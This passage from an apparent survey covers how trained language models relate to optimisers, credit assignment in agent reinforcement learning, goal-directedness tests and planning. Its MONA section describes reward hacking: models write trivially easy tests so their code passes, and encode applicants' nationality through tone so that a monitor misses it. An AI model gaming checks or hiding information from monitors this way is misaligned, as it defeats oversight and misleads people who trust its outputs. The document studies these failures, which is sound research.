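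The outcomes have to come from the environment. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's own text is simply added to its training data, training will confirm its errors. They also describe another remedy, in which an expert watches the model act and says at each step what he or she would have done. The expert has to be available while the model acts. Recordings can't replace the expert because they don't show what he or she would have done after the model's mistake.

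Douglas and colleagues tested the first remedy on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had a random one. They trained a small model on games played by experts who knew the whole code, so it predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses too. A measure of the gap between its predictions and the true outcomes was 1.39. After they trained it on its own games, with failures marked as failures, this fell to 0.18. The model's predictions became more realistic, but it played only slightly better, with accuracy rising from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the training gave it no information about the five random settings. Learning from experts was still useful, since a model trained only on random play reached 0.05% accuracy.

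They also describe a related error about the future. In each of three rounds, a player picks a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses, so the best plan is three diamonds. Suppose a model has learned from players who pick at random. These players win half the time after a first heart but only a quarter of the time after a first diamond, because they seldom pick two more diamonds. Two thirds of winning games therefore start with a heart, and when the model is asked to continue a winning game, it starts with a heart two times out of three.

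The model's prediction is correct for random players but wrong for its own play. Once it has picked a diamond, the instruction to win makes it pick diamonds in the remaining rounds too. It therefore avoids a plan it would have carried out perfectly, because it predicts bad play in the later turns.

Retraining the model on its own winning games gradually corrects this. The model now wins every game it starts with a diamond and half of those it starts with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, 2:1 and then 4:1. The chance of winning rises from 3/8 for random play to 2/3, 3/4, 5/6 and 9/10. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in any finite MDP with a fixed number of steps and a win-or-lose result at the end, as long as the original model gives every action some probability.

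This theorem is a good argument for describing a trained model as an optimiser. Enough selection for success produces a policy that one can predict from the reward alone, whatever mixture of characters the model started from. But the theorem describes the limit of this selection. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the average score of a model playing first from 0.71 to 0.83, while the measured gap between its ordinary predictions and its play when told to win fell and then rose. Large language models seem to stop well short of the limit too. The Qwen team found that reinforcement learning mostly moved probability among tokens that the original model already ranked as candidates. The theorem also covers only the task that the reward scores, so a policy that earns the most reward in training may act in any of several ways in a situation that training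 never included.

### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference

The penalty for moving away from a reference model makes the predictor and the optimiser more alike. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) begins with training that has no such penalty. The best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, so a model that could write many things ends up writing only one. This happens even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly.

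Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for the best policy under the penalty as Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, the factor exp(reward / β) measures how strongly the reward counts as evidence for a text, and the trained model is the posterior. In the two-token example, this evidence multiplies the odds of "compare configs" by 7.4, which again gives a probability of 0.76.

Filtering many replies from the original model produces this distribution without any training. The filter keeps every "compare configs" reply and keeps each of the others with a probability of about 14%. Of the replies that remain, 76% will be "compare configs". Korbak and colleagues argue more generally that filtering a model's output and training it with a penalty are two ways of approximating the same kind of target.

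At the optimum, "it maximises reward, less a penalty" and "it predicts text, given that the text scored well" describe the same probabilities, so no experiment on the scored texts could show that one description is right and the other wrong. The remaining difference is largely one of degree, which β controls. When β is large, the model stays close to its pretrained predictions, and what people usually write is a better guide to its behaviour than the reward is. As β shrinks, its output concentrates on the highest-scoring text and the reward becomes the better guide.

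Korbak and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty ruins the model, while methods that move a model towards a target distribution without maximising any reward work about as well as the standard method. They concede that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities, such as why the reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The penalty may also matter less in practice than in theory, since according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance.

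*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectories, but its maximisation ranges over all distributions of trajectories, including the parts that the environment decides. In the two-box example, suppose the prize gives a reward of 1 and β = 0.5. A model that picks at random finds the prize in half its runs. The Bayesian update makes those runs 7.4 times as probable relative to the rest, so 88% of the updated runs end with a prize. No policy can achieve that without knowing where the prize is, because the update changes the environment's probabilities as well as the model's. The equivalence holds for a single reply, where the model produces every token, but for an agent one has to hold the environment's probabilities fixed. Ortega and colleagues warn similarly about agents that choose actions by assuming success and inferring what probably led to it.

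### Tests of goal-directedness

If the contrast is one of degree, it should be possible to measure. Success rates alone won't do, because an agent can fail through lack of skill while trying everything it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

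(actual result − random result) / (result its skills would allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, and the model's skills would allow 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5, because it achieves half of the improvement over random choice that its skills allow. A less skilled model can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skills it has.

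Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the height, so it needed several readings to compare similar blocks. To find out how well a model was able to perform, the researchers first asked it only to estimate heights, then simulated the towers it would have built with estimates of that quality.

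Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got readings of 10.17 and 10.29 cm for two of them, a difference far smaller than the measurement error. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it didn't, and it built a poor pair of towers. Longer context didn't generally explain the shortfall, since the Gemini models usually did better when the researchers led them through the same steps within one conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement didn't eliminate the shortfall.

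The models came out in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable about them, though it is less clear what. A predictor of ordinary text would stop measuring early, because written accounts of people measuring things seldom include ten readings of the same block. An agent trained to keep its answers short would also stop early, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such trained-in aims could compete with the one in the prompt. They had to leave out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. When the models did this, they had no real observations to correct their mistakes.

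In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids to a goal square while it could see the whole grid. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model chose its moves based on the goal rather than a familiar layout.

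The researchers then blocked the way with a locked door and put a key elsewhere in the grid. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Where two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71% against 76%). Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress during training, since keys in games usually mean progress. Both descriptions are useful in this experiment, because the goal predicts most of the moves and what usually happens in games predicts many of the errors.

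To test whether the wrong moves fit the model's own representation of the grid, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction got about 70% of squares right. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. Some matches would arise by chance, however, because a random step is often optimal on a slightly different map. Editing the internal activity changed the model's moves only when the researchers edited all layers at once, so they have not shown that the model uses this map to choose its moves.

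What a model writes about its goals is weaker evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 saved turns from the board game Risk, played under time limits. Gemini's plans mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of cases, Claude's in 3.1%, Kimi's in 1.4% and GPT-5.1's in 0.4%. Gemini mentioned it more often as it gained ground, and in every plan once it held 20 or more territories. Models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when their plans mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns. But these averages pool all the models, and most of the turns that mentioned the objective were Gemini's, so the difference may reflect how well Gemini plays and how strong its position already was. A model can also pursue an objective without writing it down, or write one down because plans usually contain one.

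### Agent language and responsibility

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, long-standing critics of the AI industry, object to the vocabulary for a different reason. They wrote *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026) after a hacking incident in which OpenAI's software got into Hugging Face's systems, and after Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents involving their own models. Gebru and Bender regard these incidents as security failures. They argue that the phrase "runaway model" shifts responsibility from the company to its product, and that humanlike language makes the software look more powerful than it is.

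The same objection applies to the simulator view. Shanahan and colleagues recommended describing chatbots in terms of role play to counter the tendency to treat them as people, but a company can blame a character for what its chatbot does as easily as it can blame an agent.

The objection is about who should be held responsible for an action, so it can be right even if attributing goals to the agent helps to predict the action. Engineers may expect an agent to look for another way to do a task when a command fails, but their company is still responsible for which ways it left open. If anything, expecting this behavior makes the company more responsible, because it can't then call the behavior unforeseeable.

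## Training an agent when the reward comes at the end of a long run

Suppose a developer is training the agent looking for the fault on the training cluster, and the only reward is one point for naming the repeated random seed. In each training step, the current model attempts the task several times and a program scores the attempts. The trainer converts the scores into advantages, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make actions with positive advantages more probable and actions with negative advantages less probable. Computing the advantages is the hard part, because the reward may arrive hundreds of turns after the decision that earned it.

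### One training step

The simplest rule for the update is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992:

∇J = E[ R(τ) ( ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇ log π(aₙ | sₙ) ) ]

Here τ is a trajectory of n actions and R(τ) is its total reward. The formula extends the policy gradient for a single reply to everything the model wrote during a run. Trainers subtract a baseline from R(τ), and later methods differ mainly in how they compute it.

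PPO gets it from its critic, which estimates the value V of each state. In the simplest version, the advantage of an action is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the critic estimates the chance of success at 0.3 before an action and 0.5 after it, the action gets a credit of about +0.2, whatever happens later. But the critic also has to learn these values from scores, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that this is difficult when only the last token earns a reward.

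*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic and compares runs with one another. If G runs at the same task earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of run i is

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The trainer no longer has to keep a critic in memory, but according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it often samples far more replies per prompt than with PPO.

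GRPO keeps PPO's safeguard against large updates. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. In the form given by *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), the trainer maximises the average, over tokens and runs, of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token from a successful run by more than 20% brings no further gain until the trainer samples new runs. Lowering the probability of a token from a failed run by more than 20% also brings no further gain until then.

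Now suppose the agent on the cluster makes four attempts and only the first finds the repeated seed, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 and three times 0.0625, which average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful run gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failed run gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ProCAP*, divide by three instead of four when averaging the squares, which would give +1.5 and −0.5.)

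Every token in a run gets that run's advantage. Suppose the second run noticed that nobody had tested the split across two chips, launched the right comparison and then misread the result. Its good turns get the same advantage as the misreading, −0.58. If the successful run found the seed by reading the code instead, the update makes launching the comparison less probable. If all four runs were equally long and began with the same command, the contributions to that command cancel out, so the runs provide no training signal for it.

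These errors average out over enough groups, because a good step leads to success more often than its alternatives. The number of runs needed depends heavily on the length of the task.

### Why length makes credit harder to assign

Zhang's survey of credit assignment, which covers work up to July 2026, gives typical sizes for a single run:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
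| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Household game or simulated shop (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Desktop computer use (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and any error ruins the run. A correct first step then leads to success 66% of the time in a five-step task, 14% of the time in a 20-step task, and only 0.6% of the time in a 50-step task. GRPO therefore penalises the correct first step of a long task in nearly every run, and the rare successes have to outweigh all these penalties. Zhang estimates that the signal falls roughly a hundredfold for a run of 100 turns, but takes a safer position elsewhere in the survey, rejecting any universal multiplier because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions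 are related.

Successes also become too rare to learn from. When all the runs in a group earn the same score, every advantage is zero. With groups of eight, the agent in this example would fail all eight runs in 35% of groups on the 20-step task and in 96% of groups on the 50-step task.

In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured both effects while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on ALFWorld. At the peak, more than 40% of actions received positive credit in some runs and negative credit in others, despite being taken in the same state. Between 39% and 47% of training runs completed at least one subgoal but failed the task, and received zero reward, the same as runs that completed no subgoals. Contradictory credit means that training needs more runs, though it isn't necessarily a mistake, since a good action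 can precede a failure.

Agents can also learn bad habits when credit is noisy. Zhang describes experiments with RAGEN, a training framework, in which agents rewarded only for whole runs ended up repeatedly calling the same tool with the same parameters.

The runs are slow. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, report about 363 seconds for one training step on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Resetting a sandboxed computer or browser can add seconds or minutes to every run. If an agent had to wait nine hours for its comparison runs, 150 training steps would take eight weeks, even with all the runs in each step going in parallel. Some systems update the model while runs are still in progress, but then the advantages are based partly on the behavior of an older version of the model.

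### Giving credit to the right turn

One remedy is to bring back the critic but have it judge whole turns. In *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), a critic estimates the reward to expect after each complete reply, and this estimate serves as the reward for training the model's choice of tokens within that reply. The critic learns by *temporal differences*, moving its estimate for one turn towards its estimate for the next, so information about the outcome travels back through the run one turn at a time. The critic can also learn from stored runs by earlier versions of the model, which helps when new runs take a lot of time or compute.

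The drawback is that when the critic makes mistakes, the agent's actions get the wrong credit. In Feng and colleagues' tests on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO with a critic succeeded on 54.4% of tasks, compared with 72.8% for GRPO, which has no critic. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the two performed about equally, with PPO at 80.4% and GRPO at 77.6%. Critics may improve as models grow, but results from only two model sizes are weak evidence for this.

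Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, needs no critic because it compares actions taken from the same state. For every state that occurs more than once in a group of runs, the trainer collects the actions taken there and calculates the discounted reward that followed each. An action's step-level advantage is its discounted reward minus the average for that state, and this difference is sometimes divided by the standard deviation. The trainer adds the step-level advantage to the usual advantage for the whole run.

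One of their examples comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one run, the agent opens the second item on a results page, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. In another run, it clicks to the next page and never finds the product. Suppose the discount is 0.95 per step and the agent buys the right item one step after opening it. The discounted rewards are then 0.95 for opening the first item, 0.86 for opening the second and 0 for going to the next page. Their average is 0.60, so the advantages are +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. The advantages rank the three actions correctly, but opening the wrong item still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it.

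With the smaller model, GiGPO raised success on ALFWorld from GRPO's 72.8% to 86.7%, and on WebShop from 56.8% to as much as 67.4%. More than 65% of the states in ALFWorld recurred, partly because an agent that is still learning often repeats the same loop of actions. Exact matches between states may be rare in complex environments, and without any matches GiGPO is the same as GRPO. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) add in *RELACE* that different states can produce the same observation, as when two clusters print identical configuration files but run different code.

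BEACON, the method of Wang and colleagues, compares runs at milestones, the points where the agent completes a subgoal such as picking up the right object. A program detects the milestones and divides each run into segments at those points. Within a segment that ends in a milestone, an action k steps before the milestone gets a reward proportional to γᵏ. With γ = 0.95, the action that reaches the milestone gets 1 and an action three steps earlier gets 0.86. Actions after the last milestone get nothing. The trainer compares these rewards only among runs that reached the same milestone, and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. An agent that finds and heats a potato but puts it in the wrong place can therefore still get positive credit for finding and heating it.

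On ALFWorld tasks that need more than seven steps, BEACON reached 92.9%, compared with 79.5% for GiGPO and 53.5% for GRPO. The two baseline figures are identical to those Feng and colleagues had published for a single type of task, placing two objects, so they may not come from new runs on the tasks used to test BEACON. GRPO's results also vary widely between training runs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained it with three random seeds in *One Act, Many Masks*, and its success rate on the two-object tasks averaged 46.1%, with a standard deviation of 19.2 points. BEACON's 39-point lead over GRPO is still large, but its exact size is unreliable.

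BEACON's success rate across all ALFWorld tasks was 91.4%, but it dropped to 74.2% when the researchers placed the segment boundaries at random, so it matters that the boundaries fall at real subgoals. The rate fell to 23.4% when they removed the advantage for the whole run and kept only the credit for segments. Credit for segments alone can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. Someone also has to specify the milestones. A program can easily detect that an agent has picked up a pan, but for the fault on the cluster, a developer would have to decide in advance which findings count as progress.

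Branching requires no such decision. The trainer restores the state before an action and tries alternatives. Zhang proves that the average difference in final reward between branches is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect relative to an alternative, if both branches then continue under the same policy and scoring. But trying four alternatives at every turn of a 64-turn run takes 256 continuations. These are on average half as long as the run, so together they use about as much compute as 128 full runs. Trainers can reduce this work by concentrating on turns where the model was unsure. CARL, a method in Zhang's survey, updates the model only on such turns, and it matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates. Uncertainty is only a rough guide, though, because a model can be unsure about a choice that makes no difference.

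Some newer methods have a language model judge which turns mattered. ProCAP uses a separate model to label each turn for compliance with the task, use of known information and progress. In one example, an agent has to remove a song from every playlist. It deletes the song from one playlist but loses track of another that it has already seen. That turn gets +0.5 for progress and −0.6 for misusing information, a total of −0.1. Labels like these provide a signal even when all runs in a group fail. With a 9-billion-parameter model, ProCAP's average score on three sets of agent tasks was 9.9 points higher than GRPO's. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent cite its important turns when it summarises its work. If successful runs cite a turn and failed ones don't, the trainer increases that turn's credit.

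Most of this evidence comes from small models in simulated settings. The GiGPO and BEACON experiments used models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the largest model in the Self-Credit experiments had 32 billion. ALFWorld scores also leave little room to distinguish good methods, since *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 98.2% with the 7-billion-parameter model. These experiments don't show how much finer credit assignment helps a frontier model, which makes fewer elementary mistakes, or an agent that works for hundreds of turns on a live system where states seldom repeat and the trainer can't restore them.

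### When a log cannot show whether an action helped

Methods that assign credit from a text record face a limit, which Zhang proves with a case like that of the engineer and the warning light. Let Z be 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off, each with probability ½. The engineer restarts the job exactly when the light is on, so the action A always equals Z. The log contains A and the reward, which is always 1, but not Z. Two different worlds would produce this log:

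| | Light on, restart | Light on, no restart | Light off, restart | Light off, no restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts rescue jobs | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Restarts ruin jobs | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

The engineer produces only the cases in the first and last columns, where the worlds agree. The effect of restarting is the success rate if the engineer always restarted minus the success rate if they never did. This is 1 − ½ = +½ in the world where restarts rescue jobs, and ½ − 1 = −½ in the world where restarts ruin them.

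A method that uses only the log receives the same data in both worlds and must give the same answer, so it gets the sign wrong in at least one. Leaving a job alone once while the light is on, and seeing whether it fails, would settle the question.

An agent's own runs don't have this problem if the trainer has all the text the agent acted on, but a judge often gets less. ProCAP's judge gets at most five earlier turns, so if the agent acts at turn 30 on something it read at turn 3, the judge may not have the information that shows why the action was right.

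### Why training favours tasks that a program can check

All these methods need a score for each run, and training takes many runs. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* trained its smaller model on ALFWorld for 300 updates, each using eight runs at each of 16 tasks, which makes 38,400 runs. At ten minutes per run, a person would need 6,400 hours to grade them, or more than three working years. A program can check almost instantly whether the potato is in the right place, whether an answer matches the solution or whether code passes its tests, which is the main reason verifiable tasks dominate training.

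Intermediate steps are harder to check than final results. A program or another model can often verify a line of algebra, but whether a search query was a good idea depends on what the search returns. Yin and colleagues note that step-by-step supervision takes a lot of work to define and collect. For some tasks, even the final result has no clear score. Zhang's examples include judging whether a story is good and whether an experiment was informative, and he regards credit assignment with such uncertain rewards as largely unsolved.

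A developer can train an agent to find planted faults much more easily than to decide which of five open questions deserves a week of work, because a program can check whether the agent found the faults. Even on a verifiable task, the reward covers only what the program checks. Code can pass every test and still be wrong, especially if the agent wrote the tests.

### Reward hacking over several steps

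*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call it *multi-step* when the high reward requires at least two steps of the strategy together, and no single step is enough. In one of their experiments, a model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are correct, not on whether they cover the whole problem.

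Suppose a model writes tests and then writes code to pass them. Easy tests and thorough tests both earn 1 point for correctness, but the code passes all of the easy tests and only 60% of the thorough ones, so the totals are 2.0 and 1.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes the later reward back to the earlier step, which teaches the model to write easy tests. Better credit assignment can teach this faster, because the first step of a hack contributes to the reward just as the first step of a good plan does.

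MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", cuts this link. It trains each step only on its own reward:

maximise r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

To give the approval, an overseer judges how useful the action will be later, without seeing what follows. In the example, both kinds of test earn 1 point, so the model has no incentive to prefer the easy ones. It can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer.

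Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, with MONA and with ordinary training, using the same rewards. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. Compared with MONA, its measured reward was higher, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same income left very little to spare. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality almost never flagged the rewrites. With MONA,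 changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions, and the model did about as well as it could without that information.

However, the monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

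MONA's protection depends on approval that isn't based on outcomes. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hack returned because the model learned to write summaries that influenced the copy's decisions. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers.

MONA also limits an agent's ability, since the agent can't learn a good strategy that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm.

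The MONA paper tested intermediate optimisation horizons in a small grid world, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. But when the overseer's approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. For a diagnosis that takes 300 turns, a developer using MONA would need an overseer who can recognise a useful step long before it produces a result.

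## How language models plan

*Planning* means working out which actions lead to a goal, and in what order, before taking them. The agent has to recognise that a step will be useful later, and so does an overseer who approves the step in advance. A language model can plan inside the network while it computes a single token, or in the reasoning it writes before it acts. An agent can also use a separate program to compare candidate actions, or keep a plan in a file and revise it over many turns. A plan inside the network may cover only a few words and nobody can read it directly, whereas a plan file can guide weeks of work and is open to anyone.

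### Inside a single forward pass

A *forward pass* is the computation that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. The text goes through a fixed number of layers, so each token gets the same number of sequential steps however hard the problem is. Subbarao Kambhampati, a researcher in automated planning, and his colleagues argued in 2024 that a system with constant time per token can't do principled reasoning on its own. This limit rules out a long search within one pass, but not a short plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues point out in *What's the plan?* (2026) that people also plan ahead when they speak, although their general planning ability is limited.

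The best-known evidence of such a plan comes from a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out whether the model had planned the rhyme or only looked for one when it reached the last word, the researchers trained a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into *features*, each of which tends to be active for one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

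A feature can be active without affecting the output, so the researchers tested the features by changing them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". The "rabbit" features had also promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", the model became likely to end the line on "green", but only if they made the change at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about moonlight, the model originally wrote about a "peaceful night", but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

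The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their second network missed some of these features, or the model doesn't always plan. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are ones where it succeeded.

Later experiments on open models partly confirm the result. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model plans only if its representation of a later word both causes it to write that word (forward planning) and shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning). Their largest Qwen-3 model, with 14 billion parameters, did both over a very short distance. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a feature for "accountant" made it write "an" instead of "a". The smallest models always wrote "a".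 In couplets, changing the rhyme features often made the larger models switch to a new rhyme, but the new lines suited the new rhyme no better than the old lines did.

Maar and colleagues did find backward planning in couplets, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have been leading towards that rhyme. The two tests set different standards, which may explain the disagreement. A line that slightly favours its rhyme will produce that rhyme more often than chance, but it may not produce it more often than another line does when the researchers are already pushing the model towards the rhyme. Both groups found more planning in larger models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) adds that the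 strength of these representations, and the layers that hold them, vary considerably between model families.

### Whether next-token training hinders planning

A common argument against language models is that errors accumulate. If each token is wrong with probability 0.01, a 200-token answer contains an error about 87% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, consider this problem superficial, because a program that checks the output and backtracks could still recover a good plan from the model. They describe a worse problem, in which the way a model is trained prevents it from ever learning to plan.

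Their test uses a *star graph*, in which several paths start from one point. Suppose the paths are 4→7→2→9 and 4→1→8→5. The model receives the links in random order, plus the start, 4, and the goal, 5. It has to write 4, 1, 8, 5. Nothing near the start shows which way to go, but working backwards from the goal is easy, because only 8 leads to 5 and only 1 leads to 8.

In ordinary training, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. When it has to predict 8, the 1 is already in its input, so it only needs to find the link that begins with 1. It can predict every node after the first this way and ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, only predicting the first node could still train it to trace the path back from the goal.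 One wrong step in the trace makes the answer a guess, so with ten candidate operations for each of five steps, the model would have to find the one correct combination among 100,000 without partial credit. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long run has much the same difficulty.

On graphs with d paths, the trained models found the right path about 1/d of the time, no better than guessing, even though they had perfectly fitted up to 200,000 training graphs of the same shape. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models followed that path to its end almost every time, even when it was wrong. Mamba, a different network design, failed in the same way, so the fault lies in the training rather than in one architecture.

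Several changes to the training remove the failure. If the model has to write the path backwards, every step is a simple lookup, and even small models learn the task. Hiding the earlier answer tokens during training also works, but only on some of the easier graphs. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next two tokens instead of one. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, this raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. The extra prediction helps because, in the small network they analyzed, it trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then look up the node that leads there.

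Multi-token prediction helps for reasons beyond blocking the cheat. Huang and colleagues also used trees that branch at every node, so the previous node never determines the next one. On these trees, ordinary training did improve with more data, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. However, *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that multi-token prediction failed on a graph with five paths of length five, while training a model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they occur gave perfect accuracy.

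Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes the broader conclusion that next-token training is unsuited to planning. His models learned the star-graph task with next-token prediction once he masked or replaced some of the answer tokens in their training input, although his remedies became less reliable on larger graphs. He argues that the task is hard because it is so minimal that it has no smaller subtasks for a model to learn first. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) likewise finds that left-to-right models can reach perfect accuracy, but they need far more examples than diffusion models, which can fill in an answer in any order and on this task start from the goal. The star graph therefore shows that ordinary training can waste most of the information in a solved example, but it doesn't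 show that a model trained this way can't plan.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested how many steps ahead a model can plan in one pass. It asked models for only the first node, which removes the cheat, and counted a depth as reached if accuracy was detectably above chance. A tiny network trained from scratch managed three steps, GPT-4o with additional training managed five, and GPT-5.4, given a few examples and with its written reasoning switched off, managed seven. Models trained on six-step problems learned nothing, but models trained on five-step problems could then solve some problems with eight steps, so the limit seems to lie mainly in discovering the method. Earlier research that mixed short and long problems in training had reached at least 15 steps, even with small models. When Xu and colleagues trained a model to write out the backward trace, it solved 20-step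 problems after only 20 training updates.

### Written reasoning and the planning benchmarks

Writing out reasoning removes the fixed limit on a model's computation, because each token gets its own forward pass and later passes can use the result. A model can write down a state, try an action, find a conflict and return to an earlier state. Searching this way takes a lot of text. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the open model QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a block-rearranging puzzle in which unfamiliar words replaced the names of the actions.

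PlanBench, a test that Kambhampati's group published in 2023, includes a puzzle called Blocksworld, which asks for a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the same logic but changes the words, to show whether a model depends on familiar ones. The models of the time did badly on the first version and worse on the second. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded in 2024 that language models can't plan but can help with planning. They proposed that a model suggest a plan and outside programs check it against formal rules and report any errors, until a plan passes, so that the checkers guarantee the plan is valid.

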